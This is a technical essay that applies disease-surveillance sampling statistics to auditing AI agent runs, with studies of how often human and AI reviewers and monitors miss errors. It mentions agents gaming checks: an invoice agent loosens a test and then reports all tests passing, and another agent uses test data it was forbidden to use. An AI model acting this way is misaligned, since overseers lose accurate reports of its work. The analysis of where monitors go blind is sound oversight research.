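A country that wants to export livestock may have to show that its herds are free of a disease, using tests that miss some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, point out that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Surveyors instead choose a design prevalence, the infection rate that the survey should be able to detect. The design prevalence corresponds to the tolerable error rate in an audit, the herd to the batch of trajectories, and the laboratory test to the reviewer.

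In *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, Cameron and Baldock (1998) observed that most surveys until then had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. They considered these assumptions "virtually always invalid" and derived an exact formula for imperfect tests and finite populations. An auditor who reads 59 trajectories because a table gives that number is making both assumptions.

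If false alarms drop out, their exact calculation is the sum over *k* from the audit risk model, with the tolerable number of faulty trajectories filled in. Green (2025), in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, argues that ordinary computers can now do such sums directly, so that surveyors rarely need approximations. A simple one is still useful for seeing what happens. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives

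*n* = (*N* / *s*) × (1 − *b*^(1/*D*))

for a population of *N* that contains *D* faulty members. The reasoning is that each faulty trajectory has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample and a chance of *s* of being recognised there. It escapes with probability 1 − *sn*/*N*, and all *D* escape with roughly that probability to the power *D*.

In the earlier batch of 200 trajectories with 10 faulty ones, a perfect reviewer needed to read 51. By the exact sum, a reviewer with 80% sensitivity needs 64, and one with 50% sensitivity needs 103. The approximation gives 52, 65 and 104 for the same three reviewers. At 20% sensitivity it gives 259, which is more than the batch contains, so the audit can't succeed even if the reviewer reads every trajectory.

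Population size matters more when the auditor wants to detect a certain number of faulty runs rather than a certain rate. USDA APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, a guide from the American animal health inspectorate, gives sample sizes for both cases, assuming a testing protocol with 86% sensitivity. To detect 10 infected animals, inspectors have to test 59 in a herd of 200 and 300 in a herd of 1,000, about 30% each time. To detect an infection rate of 10%, they have to test 33 animals whether the herd has 1,000 or 100,000. By the same logic, an auditor who wants to rule out ten disastrous runs has to read a fixed share of the agent's runs, so the amount of reading grows with the agent's workload.

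#### Looking where errors are likely

Surveyors can reduce the extra sample size by testing the animals most likely to be ill. Suppose that 20% of an agent's runs edited a test file, and that errors are five times as common in those runs as in the others. If the overall error rate is 5%, Sergeant's formulas give a rate of 13.9% among the test-editing runs. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity who samples only those runs needs 26 trajectories instead of 74.

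The saving depends entirely on the factor of five. If errors are no more common in the runs that edited tests, 26 clean trajectories rule out only an error rate of 13.6% or more. If the factor holds for invoice errors but not for unauthorised uploads, the audit provides little evidence about uploads.

#### Carrying confidence over

Animal health services repeat their surveys, and Sergeant describes how to use the confidence gained from one survey in the next. The method lowers the posterior probability described earlier before each new survey, to allow for the chance that the disease has returned. For an agent, the equivalent risk is a model update.

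Suppose an auditor thinks an agent is equally likely to have a 5% error rate or to be error-free. After a clean audit with a detection risk of 5%, the probability that the agent is error-free is 95%. If there is a 10% chance that an update has since introduced the 5% error rate into an error-free agent, this probability falls to 86%, and a second clean audit raises it to 99%. If the auditor instead reads 59 trajectories each time with a reviewer who misses half of all errors, the detection risk is 22%. With the same chance of a bad update between audits, the probability is 82% after the first clean audit and 93% after the second. Regular audits can therefore make up for a mediocre reviewer, as long as the reviewer doesn't miss the same errors every time.

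### The limit after a clean audit

Often the reading is already done, and the auditor wants to know what it rules out. Solving the formula for *p* gives the upper limit after *n* clean reviews:

*p* = (1 − *b*^(1/*n*)) / *s*

This is the perfect reviewer's limit divided by *s*, or roughly 3/(*ns*) at 95% confidence. It turns out as follows:

| Clean reviews | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.2 |
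|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 24.8% |
| 119 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

If a reviewer misses half of all errors, 59 clean reviews rule out error rates above about 10%, not 5%. If the reviewer catches only 5% of errors, 59 clean reviews rule out only rates above 99%, so the audit establishes almost nothing. After 1,000 clean reviews, even that reviewer would rule out error rates above 6%.

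An auditor can also combine the results of two audits by different reviewers. Sergeant does this by multiplying the probabilities that each audit finds no errors. For example, if a person who catches 80% of errors checks 37 trajectories and a scanner that catches 50% checks 60 others, the probability that both audits come out clean at a 5% error rate is 0.96^37 × 0.975^60, or 4.8%.

### A judge that never flags anything

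Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, are much more pessimistic about clean results. They studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored its conversations, and an automatic gate passed or failed each one. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the gate failed none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone who sees only the gate's 0% "cannot bound the true rate at all" without separate human data.

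Their argument uses the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a standard correction that estimates the true defect rate from the share of cases flagged. When no cases are flagged, it returns zero or a negative number, however many defects there are. They take this to mean that the absence of flags carries no information.

An estimate of zero can still come with a useful upper limit, as it did for the perfect reviewer's 59 clean trajectories. A clean audit limits the product *ps*. If the reviewer flags none of 100 conversations, *ps* is probably below 3%, and the limit on *p* depends on how small *s* might be.

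In Zhang and colleagues' batch, *s* might be zero. The gate caught none of the 23 defects, and their 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 0 to 14.3%. Dividing 3% by zero gives no limit, so their conclusion holds for this gate, and running it on another 10,000 conversations would not help. The gate's design also suggests that *s* is zero. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or violated a hard-coded check, and it did not use the quality scores. The language model wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate still passed every one.

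The conclusion fails for a judge whose sensitivity has a known lower limit above zero. If earlier tests have shown that a judge catches at least 10% of the errors in question, and it flags none in 100 conversations, the auditor can rule out an error rate above about 30%. If it flags none in 1,000, the auditor can rule out a rate above about 3%. The overall confidence is somewhat below 95%, because the limit on *s* could be wrong too. The auditor does need human data, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but can use that data to establish the judge's sensitivity once and then apply the result to later batches, provided that the agent keeps making the same kinds of errors.

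A lack of flags can also be a sign that the reviewing software isn't working. A reviewer with a 4% false-alarm rate has less than a 2% chance of flagging nothing in 100 error-free trajectories, so an auditor who gets no flags in a sample that size should check the software.

### What it costs to check the flags

Everything so far assumes that somebody checks each flag, which takes more work when the reviewer raises many false alarms. On the held-out benchmarks, one of Mohl and colleagues' scanners for leaked answers had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, this scanner has to read 85 transcripts. Even if none contains a violation, it will flag about 14 for a person to check.

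The same scanner prompt run on a different model had a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 95%. It needs 142 transcripts but raises only about 7 false alarms. In general, the number of false alarms from an error-free agent is about

3 × (1 − *t*) / (*ps*)

at 95% confidence. When a machine does the reading and people do the checking, the less sensitive scanner may well be cheaper for the same assurance. That comparison considers only the average sensitivity, however, and the scanner that misses more errors could be completely blind to some of them.

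Checking also introduces misses, because the checker may dismiss a correct flag. USDA APHIS warns that a protocol with near-perfect specificity will have lower sensitivity, and that the sample size has to allow for this. The *s* in the formula is therefore the sensitivity of the whole procedure. If the reviewer flags 80% of errors and the checker upholds 90% of the correct flags, *s* is 72%, and the sample needed for a 5% limit rises from 74 to 82.

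### When nobody checks them

Without checks, a flag no longer proves that there is an error, and the auditor can't insist on a sample with no flags. The alternative is a cut-point, the largest number of flags that the auditor will accept. If a share *p* of trajectories is faulty, the reviewer flags each one with probability

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

For an error-free agent this is 1 − *t*. The auditor looks for a sample size and a cut-point such that an agent at the tolerable error rate stays within the cut-point at most 5% of the time, and an error-free agent stays within it at least, say, 95% of the time. AusVet's *FreeCalc*, an online calculator based on Cameron and Baldock's method, searches for the smallest such sample.

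Even a few false alarms enlarge it a good deal. epiR's *Sample size to achieve a desired surveillance system sensitivity*, the documentation of a statistics package, has an example with 5,000 dairy herds, a design prevalence of 5%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. The answer is 194 herds with a cut-point of 7, when a survey with perfect specificity would need about 62. (The accompanying text gives the specificity as 1.00 and treats 7 positive herds as a failure. But the code uses 0.98, and 194 herds meet the stated requirements only if 7 positives still pass.)

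The scanner with 70% sensitivity and 84% specificity flags 16.0% of trajectories from an error-free agent and 18.7% from an agent with a 5% error rate. Telling the two agents apart takes about 2,100 trajectories, with a cut-point near 370 flags. If someone checks the flags to rule out false alarms, 85 trajectories are enough.

An auditor who can't review such a large sample will fail good agents instead. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* shows this for surveys of tapeworm infection that aim to rule out a rate of 1% with 99% confidence. With a test sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%, a sample of 100 people passes only if it has at most one positive test. A region with no infection would pass only 8.7% of the time with that sample size, compared with 93% of the time with 7,500 people.

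### Correcting an estimated rate

False alarms also distort an estimate of the error rate, and here the Rogan-Gladen correction is useful. It solves the expression for *q* to get the true rate:

*p* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

The reviewer in the two-by-two table flagged 78 of 1,000 trajectories, or 7.8%. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, the correction gives 0.038 / 0.76 = 5%, which is the true rate.

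The correction can be large when a reviewer has low sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues apply it to a hypothetical gate that reports defects in 10% of cases. If the gate's sensitivity is between 18% and 22% and its specificity is between 95% and 100%, the true defect rate is between 29% and 56%. They present this only as an illustration, because they did not measure specificity and their sensitivity figure is based on recurring patterns rather than single conversations.

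The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by *s* + *t* − 1 magnifies the random variation in the flags along with everything else, so the variance of the estimate is

*q*(1 − *q*) / (*n* × (*s* + *t* − 1)²)

For a perfect reviewer this reduces to *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *s* = 0.70, *t* = 0.84 and a true rate of 5%, *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.152 instead of 0.0475, about 3.2 times as large. Dividing by (0.54)² multiplies the variance by another 3.4, so this scanner has to read about 11 times as many trajectories as a perfect reviewer for the same precision. To estimate a rate near 5% to within one point, it would need about 20,000 trajectories instead of about 1,800.

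Checking the flags avoids most of this increase. The auditor then divides the rate of confirmed errors by *s*, and the sample grows by a factor of (1 − *ps*) / (*s*(1 − *p*)), which is about 1/*s* when errors are rare. For the same scanner the factor is 1.45, so about 2,650 trajectories would be enough, and a person would have to check roughly 500 of them. The sample also grows as sensitivity falls in Mohl and colleagues' planning figures. Estimating a 10% violation rate to within 5 points with checked flags takes 147 transcripts at 95% sensitivity, 177 at 80% and 292 at 50%.

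As *s* + *t* approaches 1, the required sample grows without limit. A reviewer with *s* + *t* = 1 flags faulty and sound trajectories equally often, so the flags are no better than random. Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos (2000) note in *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters* that even an infinite sample can't give an accurate estimate with such a test. A test that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, if the user knows it is always wrong.

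When flags go unchecked, the estimate also depends heavily on the exact specificity. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and the scanner has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%, so it flags 18.7% of trajectories. If the auditor believes the specificity is 85%, the corrected estimate is 6.7%. If the auditor instead believes the sensitivity is 71%, the estimate is 4.9%. The error in specificity matters more because specificity applies to the 95% of trajectories that are sound, while sensitivity applies only to the 5% that are faulty.

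Rahme and colleagues calculated how much this uncertainty matters for a condition that affects fewer than 10% of people. If the sensitivity and specificity are both known to be exactly 90%, a sample of 1,473 gives an interval four percentage points wide that contains the true rate 95% of the time on average. If the sensitivity could be anywhere between 85% and 95%, that average falls only to 94.7%. If the specificity is equally uncertain, the average falls to 58.9%. An auditor who leaves flags unchecked therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely, which requires examining many sound trajectories.

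## How often human and AI reviewers miss errors

Auditors need a value for sensitivity to calculate sample size, and they often have to guess it. Mohl and colleagues, for example, assumed 80% for people and 50% for scanners in their plan. Several studies from 2026 have since measured the share of errors that reviewers miss, with results ranging from less than a tenth to all of them. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the reviewers had to find and who decided what counted as an error.

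Measuring a reviewer's miss rate requires knowing where the errors are. Researchers can have people read the trajectories carefully to find errors, then count how many of those errors the reviewer also flagged. This method uses natural errors, but only those that people found. Researchers can also plant errors, which gives them a complete list of the planted errors, but real errors may be easier or harder to spot.

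Many studies ask an AI judge whether an output is correct, so a "positive" is a good output and sensitivity measures how often the judge recognises good work. The miss rate for errors is 1 minus the specificity (the true-negative rate), and a judge with high sensitivity may still miss most errors. For example, Zhang and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues (2025) that found true-negative rates below 25%, which means the judges missed more than 75% of the wrong outputs. The same definitions apply to AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark in which AI judges decide whether a web agent succeeded and experts' reviews serve as the truth.

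### Scanners checked against human graders

Mohl and colleagues' scanners looked for flaws in benchmarks rather than errors by agents, but the task resembles an audit. Human graders scored the trajectories from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear violation that affects the result), and a score of 2 or more counted as a violation. On the held-out benchmarks, the estimated sensitivities were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

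| Kind of flaw | Violations people confirmed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | 62 | 70% (58–84) | 42% (33–53) |
| Answer format was unclear | 20 | 25% (13–51) | 45% (27–70) |
| Answer could be guessed | 19 | 93% (80–100) | 44% (29–64) |
| Tools were broken | 10 | 74% (42–100) | 17% (0–46) |

Both models had the same prompts, and neither was consistently better. Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise the scanners, so they regard these figures as a reasonable lower bound on what scanners can do.

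GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed violations involving unclear answer formats (70%), but its estimated sensitivity is 25%. The graders aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged trajectories from each benchmark, but most trajectories were unflagged, so each violation found among the unflagged ones represents many others that nobody read. The 25% estimate therefore gives each missed violation about seven times the weight of each one the scanner caught. An auditor who mostly reads flagged trajectories and skips this correction will greatly overestimate the scanner's sensitivity.

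The graders of the held-out benchmarks could also see the scanners' output. A grader who reads a scanner's explanation of a violation may be more likely to agree with it, and one who sees no flag may read less closely. Both effects would make the scanner look more sensitive than it is. On the development set, where graders didn't see this output, GPT-5.4 caught 53% of the cases in which the agent had access to the answer, compared with 70% on the held-out set. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better on the development set, catching 47% compared with 42%, and the two sets contained different benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the graders were influenced.

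A good result on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Sonnet 4.6 caught an estimated 98% of guessable answers on the development set, which Mohl and colleagues had used to tune the prompts, but 44% on the held-out benchmarks. The 98% estimate was based on only 10 confirmed violations.

Sonnet 4.6 did worst on broken tools. Its sensitivity there was about 17% and its specificity was 92%, which add up to 1.09, barely above the 1.00 expected from random flagging. Commands often fail in an agent's ordinary work, so identifying broken tools requires information about which failures the designers intended. For example, CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, deliberately leaves Python packages uninstalled because setting up the software is part of the task. Reviewers of coding agents need similar background, since a failing test may reveal a fault in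 the program or may be out of date.

### Noticing an error without reporting it

The automatic gate that Zhang and colleagues studied on a coffee-ordering agent missed far more. It caught none of 23 defects in one batch and 2 of 9 recurring problems in another (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In both cases, people had identified the problems by reading the conversations in full. The count of nine excludes errors that occurred only once.

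The two results seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with two catches in conversations 166 to 196, but report that it flagged nothing in conversations 166 to 265, which include the smaller batch. The catches may have come from a log of low quality scores that the software kept separately from the gate.

The result of 0 out of 23 covers the whole process, from reading a conversation to raising an alarm, so the language model may have failed to recognise the defects, or it may have recognised them and had no way to report them. Zhang and colleagues argue that it was mostly the latter. The model scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. By a keyword count, 114 of the model's 125 notes on suspected bugs described a problem with the contents of the cart or the confirmation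 of an order. The model scored 113 of those 114 problems under brand voice, because the form had no better place for them.

People found 30 recurring problems across all batches, and half fell into categories the form lacked. Of those, eight were about keeping track of the order, three about safeguards such as asking for confirmation, two about recovering from a misunderstanding, and two about safety issues such as allergens.

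The gate did not use the scores, so even a perfect form would not have changed its verdicts. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had returned no response. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent had answered and the model had written a note about quality.

A developer could fix this part of the miss rate without a better model by adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. It's less clear how many defects that would catch, because nobody checked whether the model's 125 notes were correct. The model wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but when two people labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Unless those two people missed most of the defects, many of the notes must have been false alarms. It's plausible that the model often detects the defect, but these data don't establish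 its sensitivity.

### Errors that no single step reveals

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the problems by how much of the conversation a reviewer needs to see. A reviewer can spot an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language from a single turn, but has to compare turns to find other errors. In one scripted conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer who looks only at the agent's last reply may find it polite. To see the danger, the reviewer has to check the allergy against the drinks already in the cart.

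In another conversation, the customer asks for the total, asks two questions about caffeine and coffee strength, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. The agent has to remember which proposal the customer means. If it has lost track or changed the price in the meantime, a reviewer who reads only the last turn won't be able to tell.

Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's ability to catch errors as "medium" for the invented statistic and the wrong language, "low" for items that wrongly appear in the cart, and close to none for a lost reference to an earlier proposal. These ratings are judgements about examples, not measured rates, and they are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the judge catches single-turn errors reliably. The test program that produced the conversations deliberately included many difficult, multi-turn situations, so the easier errors would probably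 make up a larger share in conversations with ordinary customers.

An error within a single turn can also be hard to check. If the agent quotes the wrong price, the reviewer has to compare the price in its reply with the cart that the software returned.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that scattered information causes misses. Their paper, *DiscoveryAgent*, describes an AI system of the same name that does computational research and saves an organised record of every step. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research agents, including DiscoveryAgent, and altered 25 in each set to make the results look better. They then asked AI auditors to identify the altered claims using each agent's records.

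On DiscoveryAgent's records, the strongest auditor model reached an F1 score of 0.965. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are correct). Because precision can't exceed 1, an F1 of 0.965 requires a sensitivity of at least 93%, so the model missed at most 7% of the altered claims. With the report but no records, F1 fell to 0.268.

The miss rate was this low partly because the task was unusually well defined. The auditors had a list of specific claims, half of them wrong, and could look up each one. A reviewer of an ordinary trajectory has no such list and has to decide which of thousands of steps to check.

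The same model made more mistakes with the other agents' records. In a report by Kosmos, another research agent, one altered claim raised the share of stars with data in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary referred to another file instead of giving the true figure. In another case, five of nine auditors caught an altered error rate whose true value was in a notebook's output rather than the main table.

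Auditors also had difficulty detecting an omission. One report originally warned that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. After Queen and colleagues removed the warning, all three auditors passed the claim. The evidence was spread over separate experiments, and no single record linked them. The invoice agent made a similar omission in its closing message, reporting that all tests pass without mentioning that it had loosened one of them.

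These examples suggest that developers can lower a reviewer's miss rate by keeping better records. But Queen and colleagues compared their own system's records with competitors', and the records differed in more than how well they were organised.

### How subtle errors compare with blatant ones

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared subtle and blatant versions of the same kind of error in research papers, which the studies of agents don't do. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers, only eleven of them on the machine learning papers. They scored the reviews against the list of planted errors, with three language models deciding by majority whether a review had identified each one.

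The longest paper here had 19 pages, and people write papers for readers, whereas a trajectory contains failed attempts and pages of command output. But both contain claims that a reviewer can compare with evidence elsewhere in the record.

The best reviewer caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics (plus or minus 6.2 percentage points) and the best in machine learning caught 81.1% (plus or minus 5.3), so even these missed 29% and 19%. Two small models that their developers had trained specifically for reviewing papers caught less than 3%. The remaining reviewers caught the following shares on average:

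| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Reviewers caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every row, though the difference was sometimes modest. Reviewers also differed widely from one another, which the average does not show. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 42% of the subtle numerical errors in astrophysics and all of the blatant ones.

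Reviewers unexpectedly caught more of the "subtle" general errors than of the "clear" ones. A subtle error was typically a typo, such as "affect" instead of "effect", while a clear one might be a contradiction between the methods and the results. The contradiction matters more to the argument, but it is harder to find because a reviewer has to compare distant passages instead of reading one line. An auditor who grades errors by harm therefore can't assume that the more harmful ones are easier to catch.

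Zubeldia and colleagues compared the language models' decisions with a person's for only one paper. The person agreed with 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the models credited a reviewer with finding an error and the person disagreed, so the true miss rates may be slightly higher than reported.

### What the reviewer is told to look for

The missing categories on the ordering agent's form have a counterpart in the instructions that reviewers get. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same astrophysics papers with three different prompts. The shortest was one sentence asking for a referee report. A 471-word version named the four types of error and gave brief examples, and the longest ran to nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions. The models caught these shares of the planted errors:

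| Model | One sentence | Names the error types | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

For two of the three models, naming the types produced at least as large a gain as the detailed instructions. On the machine-learning papers, where the one-sentence prompt gave similar results, naming the types raised detection by 12 to 38 percentage points.

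In astrophysics the extra detections came with more false alarms. On papers without planted errors, 17% to 27% of the flags from the 471-word prompt were clearly wrong, compared with 1% to 9% for the one-sentence prompt. (This is the share of flags that are false. The false-alarm rate used so far, 1 − *t*, is the share of sound trajectories that get flagged, and the two can differ a lot.)

These gains probably overstate what an auditor can expect, because the prompts named the exact types of error the researchers had planted. An auditor of agent trajectories can tell reviewers to look for loosened tests and unauthorised uploads, but may not anticipate the next shortcut an agent finds. Such instructions can reduce the miss rate for known types of error without changing it for others.

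### Evidence that nobody opens

Reviewers in Zubeldia and colleagues' study did worst on citation errors. A typical planted error changed a number that the paper attributed to earlier work, so the surest way to find it was to open the cited work. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had access to the online archive that holds most of these works. With detailed instructions, it caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics, but its run records show that it never retrieved a cited paper. SKEPTHICAL, the researchers' own system, must retrieve cited papers before it can finish, and it caught 47%.

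This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where SKEPTHICAL caught 53% of the citation errors and Claude Code 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had already learned much of that literature in training. An auditor can't count on this for trajectories, because no model will have been trained on the company's invoices or test files. The reviewer has to open the files, and the auditor may have to make sure it does.

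SKEPTHICAL checks only some of a paper's claims. Its citation module selects about one statement for every 10,000 characters, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious. When the module missed an error, the main reason was that it had never selected the statement, even though the system as a whole had "read" the paper. An audit can therefore include every trajectory and still be subject to sampling risk within each one.

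This is one way length could raise the miss rate. A reviewer limited to ten or so statements checks a smaller share of a longer document, and would check only a tiny share of a trajectory as long as a novel. Mohl and colleagues also mention long trajectories as a difficulty for human graders. But none of these studies compares long and short trajectories that are otherwise alike, so the size of the effect is unknown.

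### People checking an agent's research

Measurements of human reviewers are rarer. Queen and colleagues generated a research paper from one of DiscoveryAgent's runs and inserted errors that misrepresented what the code or logs showed. Eight people had an hour each to find errors. Four got the paper and the code, and the other four also got the run's records and an AI audit agent that could answer questions about them.

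The four people with only the paper and the code found one inserted error in total, an average of 0.25 each. Those with the audit agent found an average of 3.5.

These counts imply a minimum miss rate for the first group. If four people found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, at least one of them found four or more, so the paper contained at least four. The four people without the audit agent therefore had at least 16 chances in total to find an inserted error and found one. Their miss rate was at least 94%, far above the 20% that Mohl and colleagues assumed for human graders. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 6% would need to read more than 950 trajectories, rather than 59, to rule out an error rate of 5%.

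The experiment shows that a finished report and the code can be a very poor basis for an audit, even when the reviewers know they are looking for errors. It is weak evidence of how well people review agents in general, because there were only four reviewers, they had one hour, and they read a paper about the run rather than the trajectory. If an inserted error contradicted only the logs, they had nothing to compare it with, and more careful reading would not have helped. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the records, because the second group got both.

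### Errors missing from the answer key

Twenty of the first group's 21 findings and 19 of the second group's 33 matched no inserted error. Some of these may have been false alarms, but others may have been real errors in the paper that nobody had inserted. During the study, an audit agent found an error of this kind when it traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to a download of test data that DiscoveryAgent was not supposed to use.

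The same uncertainty affects every miss rate that treats human labels as the truth. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors missing from those labels can only make a judge look better than it is. This is true of a gate that flags nothing, because it also missed every error the labelers missed, but for a reviewer that raises flags, the effect depends on which errors the labelers missed.

The scanner that caught 17 of the 32 cases marked by people, and raised 18 apparent false alarms, had a measured sensitivity of 53%. If people had overlooked eight violations, the true total would be 40. The scanner's sensitivity would then be 63% (25 of 40) if all eight were among its apparent false alarms, or 43% (17 of 40) if it had missed them too.

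Rereading the 18 flagged trajectories would reveal the first kind of gap. This is worth doing because Mohl and colleagues report that their scanners found some issues that people would have struggled to identify without help. The second kind is much harder to detect because it occurs in trajectories that neither the scanner nor the graders flagged.

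## Estimating the miss rate by planting known errors

An auditor can avoid gaps in the answer key by planting known errors in some trajectories, mixing those trajectories with ordinary ones, and counting how many planted errors the reviewer catches. Software testers have had a version of this method since the 1970s, and many airports use one every day to test the people who X-ray luggage.

### Mills's estimate

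Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed inserting known errors into a program at random and then testing it for both the inserted errors and its own. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the share of inserted errors that the testers catch is roughly the share of the program's own errors that they have caught.

The same reasoning works for trajectories. Suppose an auditor plants 20 errors, and the reviewer finds 16 of them along with 8 natural errors. The reviewer caught 80% of the planted errors, so the 8 natural ones are probably about 80% of those in the material. That suggests 8 / 0.8, or 10 natural errors, of which the reviewer missed 2. In general, the estimate is

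natural errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

An estimate from planted errors covers only the trajectories the reviewer read. If the reviewer read 200 out of 10,000, the auditor still has to allow for sampling before concluding anything about the other 9,800.

With so few errors, the estimate is also rough. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method, both when the amount of testing is fixed in advance and when the testers decide as they go how much to test. In the example, the reviewer found 24 errors, 16 of them planted. If the material had contained 17 natural errors, the chance that at least 16 of the 24 would be planted ones is only 4%. With 16 natural errors, the chance is 6%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that there were no more than 16 natural errors. The reviewer found eight of them, so may have missed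 anywhere from none to eight.

After a clean audit, Mills's estimate is zero, as the Rogan-Gladen estimate was, so the auditor needs the sensitivity itself to calculate the sample size or the upper limit.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

In threat image projection, the software of an airport X-ray machine adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the procedure. If the screener watching the images reports a threat within a set time, the software records a hit, and otherwise a miss. In both cases, it then displays a message that the threat was fake.

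Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report the largest set of results in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), which analysed four years of records from one European airport. The machines showed 728 screeners about 1.2 million fake items, in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found a fake had to examine the same bag again without it, since a bag with a fake knife may also contain a real one.

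For hold baggage, the software can show prepared images of whole bags, because the screener never sees the passenger. Hofer and Schwaninger studied a set that combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags of varying difficulty. The set also included every bag without its bomb, which makes it possible to measure false alarms. This is harder for hand luggage, because the cabin system logged every alarm on a bag without a fake in the same way. A real gun and a hairdryer mistaken for one would have produced the same entry.

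Auditing trajectories is more like screening hold luggage, because the records are complete before anyone reviews them. That leaves time to prepare and check the versions with planted errors.

### How to plant an error in a trajectory

The auditor first lists the types of error that matter and how severe each can be. For the invoice agent, the list might include wrong totals, loosened tests and unauthorised uploads. A wrong total could range from one cent on one invoice to thousands of dollars on every invoice.

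The planted errors should include these types in roughly the proportions in which the agent makes them. Otherwise, the auditor has to reweight the results. For example, a reviewer who catches all ten planted uploads and six of ten planted loosened tests has caught 80% of the planted errors. If nine tenths of the agent's errors are loosened tests and the rest are uploads, the estimated sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or 64%.

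Next, the auditor needs trajectories that are probably free of errors. If a trajectory already contains a natural error, a flag on it may have nothing to do with the planted one. These trajectories should come from outside the audit sample, so that the reviewer doesn't read two versions of the same run.

The auditor plants one error in each trajectory and makes the later steps agree with it. For example, suppose that in a sound run the agent corrected its rounding and the invoice test passed at 107.11. To plant the loosened test, the auditor deletes the correction and inserts an edit that widens the tolerance to 0.05. Every later output that prints the total must then show 107.10, and the list of changed files must include the test file. If the agent opens the test again, the new tolerance must appear there. If the total changes from 107.10 to 107.11 for no reason, a reviewer who notices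 has found a mistake in the auditor's editing rather than the planted error.

It may be easier to change one step and let the agent continue from there, because the computer then produces the later outputs itself. But the agent may notice the error and undo it.

Someone other than the person who planted the error should then check that the record shows it and that the trajectory contains no other errors. Mohl and colleagues saw the need for this check when they created artificial violations to help develop their scanners. (They left these out of their reported performance figures.) In some cases they gave agents access to the correct solution, but the agents often ignored it and tried to do the task honestly, even when this meant failing. The transcripts rarely showed a clear violation, so a scanner that flagged nothing in them had not necessarily missed anything.

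#### Mixing them in

The reviewer shouldn't know which trajectories contain planted errors, so file names, dates and formatting must not reveal them. The person who keeps the list of planted errors should take no part in the review.

It's harder to decide how many planted errors to mix in. Airports add fakes to between 1% and 4% of bags. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, so a reviewer may do better in a batch full of planted errors than in ordinary work. But at a rate of 2.9%, an auditor who wants to plant 20 errors needs a batch of about 690 trajectories. Airports can keep the rate low because screeners see so many bags that the average screener in the study still encountered 345 fakes every six months.

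If an auditor adds 20 planted trajectories to a sample of only 130, the planted ones make up 13% of the total. The auditor could instead plant a few errors in each of many audits and wait for the results to accumulate. The planted share should matter less for an AI reviewer that reads each trajectory in a separate session, because it doesn't remember how many errors it has recently seen.

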